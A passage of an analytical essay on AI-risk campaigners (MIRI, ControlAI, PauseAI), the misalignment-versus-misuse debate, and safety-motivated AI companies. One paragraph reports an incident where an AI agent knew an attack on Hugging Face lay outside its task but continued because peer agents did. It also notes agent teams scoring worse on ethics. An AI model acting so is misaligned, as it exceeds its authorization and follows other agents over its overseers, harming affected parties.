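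Someone who fears only misuse might change one number, putting the risk if their country wins at just 5% because they trust their own government to keep its superintelligence under control and use it well. Rushing then lowers the risk from 10% to 5% if the rival holds back, and it also helps if the rival rushes. Their government should therefore rush whatever the rival does, and so should the rival if its leaders think the same about themselves. Someone who believes that nobody can control superintelligence has no such reason to rush, because winning would be as deadly as losing.

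The person who made this argument for MIRI openly acknowledged its weak point. If AI were easy to direct at a concrete task such as building nanotechnology, that person would rather use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world than pursue a treaty. Fear of misalignment leads people to support a halt only if they also think nobody can solve the problem in time. Someone more hopeful can take the same fear as a reason to build AI first and do so carefully.

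Governments may hear it that way too. A general warned that AI could destroy everyone may remember only that AI is extraordinarily powerful. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that stories about existential risk increase anxiety about China "winning" the AI race, and that export controls on chips then look like safety measures. Wang adds that the resulting tension might raise the risk as much as reduce it.

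Solving misalignment inside a company wouldn't remove the fear of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, but argue that many current alignment methods probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. A system that reliably obeys its user will also obey a terrorist, unless something else stops it. They want better ways of controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance. So one can take misalignment seriously, keep working on it, and still conclude that companies can't fix everything themselves.

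### Companies founded in the name of safety

The history of the AI companies is the best evidence for the critics. MIRI spent years warning that smarter-than-human AI could kill everyone, and some of the people who listened started companies to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that "doomer" writings inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been crucial to the decision to start the company, and had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took general AI seriously.

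People worried about dangerous AI then founded two more organizations to build AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence.

The founders' reasoning has much in common with the campaigners'. Both groups think that advanced AI is dangerous, that it may come soon, and that one company can't prevent it by stopping alone. The founders also thought that careful people could make it safe, so they concluded that careful people should build it. Miotti complains in Persuasion that Altman has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's survival, yet describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

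The fear of misalignment had effects beyond the remedies the critics discuss. It sent money to safety teams inside companies and also helped create some of those companies. But the founders had other motives, including scientific ambition and the hope of enormous profits, and OpenAI's founders also worried that Google would control the technology. Large firms were already investing in AI research, so nobody can say how much later today's models would have arrived if MIRI had kept quiet.

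### A halt that waits for a technical solution

MIRI's history also gives the critics some support. It asked for a halt only after its leaders had lost hope in alignment research, which fits the idea that people who fear misalignment try technical remedies first. However, MIRI did that research outside the AI companies, so the remedy was technical but not in-house.

Even the halt depends on a technical result, since MIRI says on its website that AI development should stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann (2026) quotes this statement in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* to show that some of the strongest opponents of AI development still treat alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all.

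Großmann has three objections to that idea. First, people disagree about what they want from AI, and they change their minds, partly because of AI itself. Second, no general method can certify that a complex system will behave well in every situation it might meet. Third, systems that behave well alone can do harm together. In one experiment he cites, teams of agents built from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

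Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution could delay measures that people need now. That worry applies more to in-house research than to a halt, which is itself a drastic measure. If he is right that nobody can solve alignment in general, MIRI's sentence also implies a permanent halt, which he does not ask for. He wants society to keep adapting to AI, with continuous monitoring and institutions that can absorb shocks.

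The sentence leaves out part of MIRI's position, because MIRI's draft treaty sets further conditions for ending the halt. Großmann's criticism is fair to the website but less fair to the treaty, although alignment remains the condition that MIRI talks about most.

### Who is responsible, and who decides

The critics can accept that MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI want more than in-house fixes and still object to how they campaign. Their best reply is probably that a government could halt AI development without anyone saying who created the danger, who should answer for it, or who gets to decide what happens next. But that is a different objection from the claim that the misalignment framing leaves the remedy with the companies.

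Großmann notes that METR, the outside evaluator, called the Hugging Face breach a "misalignment incident", and that one agent recognized that the attack was outside its intended task but carried on because its peers were doing it. That label describes what the agents did, but OpenAI also ran the test without its usual safeguards or monitoring and missed early warnings. Someone who hears only about misaligned agents may think that nobody was careless. Großmann warns that if people call every harmful result misalignment after the fact, the word stops explaining anything, and he wants those who deploy AI agents or give them resources to remain identifiable and accountable.

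#### MIRI

The criticism fits MIRI best. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky described researchers who expect a catastrophe but think that others would carry on if they quit. He wanted the rest of humanity to "help the industry solve its collective action problem". This is a generous way to describe companies he thinks are about to kill everyone, since he presents them as trapped and asks outsiders to rescue them.

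MIRI is a little sterner on its home page, saying that the people building these systems "cannot be relied upon to stop in time". Even so, it proposes a worldwide moratorium without demanding that anyone answer for the risks already taken. MIRI does say who would decide, since its draft treaty would require the United States and China to agree on major changes, with advice from technical experts. Everyone else would depend on those two governments, which would not satisfy a critic who asks "safety for whom?", as Wang does.

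MIRI has a practical reason to be mild, since a treaty needs the cooperation of governments that are proud of their AI companies. Yudkowsky may also be right that each company is in a trap. But people can still be responsible for walking into a trap, and some of these companies' founders had read his warnings before starting them.

#### ControlAI

ControlAI says different things to different audiences. In Persuasion, Miotti accuses the leading companies of "actively worsening the problem" by making AI as autonomous as possible and removing people from its development. He also complains that politicians have heard only the executives' stories about profits. An AlgorithmWatch researcher could agree with much of this criticism.

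The statement that ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign contains no such accusation. It names no company, and it cites the heads of AI companies alongside Nobel laureates as people who have warned of the danger. This probably makes it easier to sign. It also means that more than a hundred politicians have publicly linked AI to extinction without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

ControlAI's draft bill is much tougher. It would punish people and companies that build superintelligence, and leave most of the decisions to the Home Secretary, who answers to Parliament. The critics' reply therefore fails against the bill on superintelligence. But the bill would do nothing for someone who lost a job because of a biased screening program, and many of the critics care most about responsibility for harms of that kind.

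#### PauseAI

Of the three organizations, PauseAI most directly addresses the question of who decides. Its demands for democratic control and for a ban on training AI with copyrighted material would make sense even if researchers solved alignment.

PauseAI is more ambivalent about blame. It broke with PauseAI US partly over hostility towards people who work for AI companies, but its British chapter's open letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise. Holding a named company to its promise is close to what the critics mean by accountability.

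The weak point is PauseAI's newer demand for a pause that lasts until binding international safety standards are in place. The people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. If governments relied mainly on their advice to write the standards, the companies could help decide when the pause ends.
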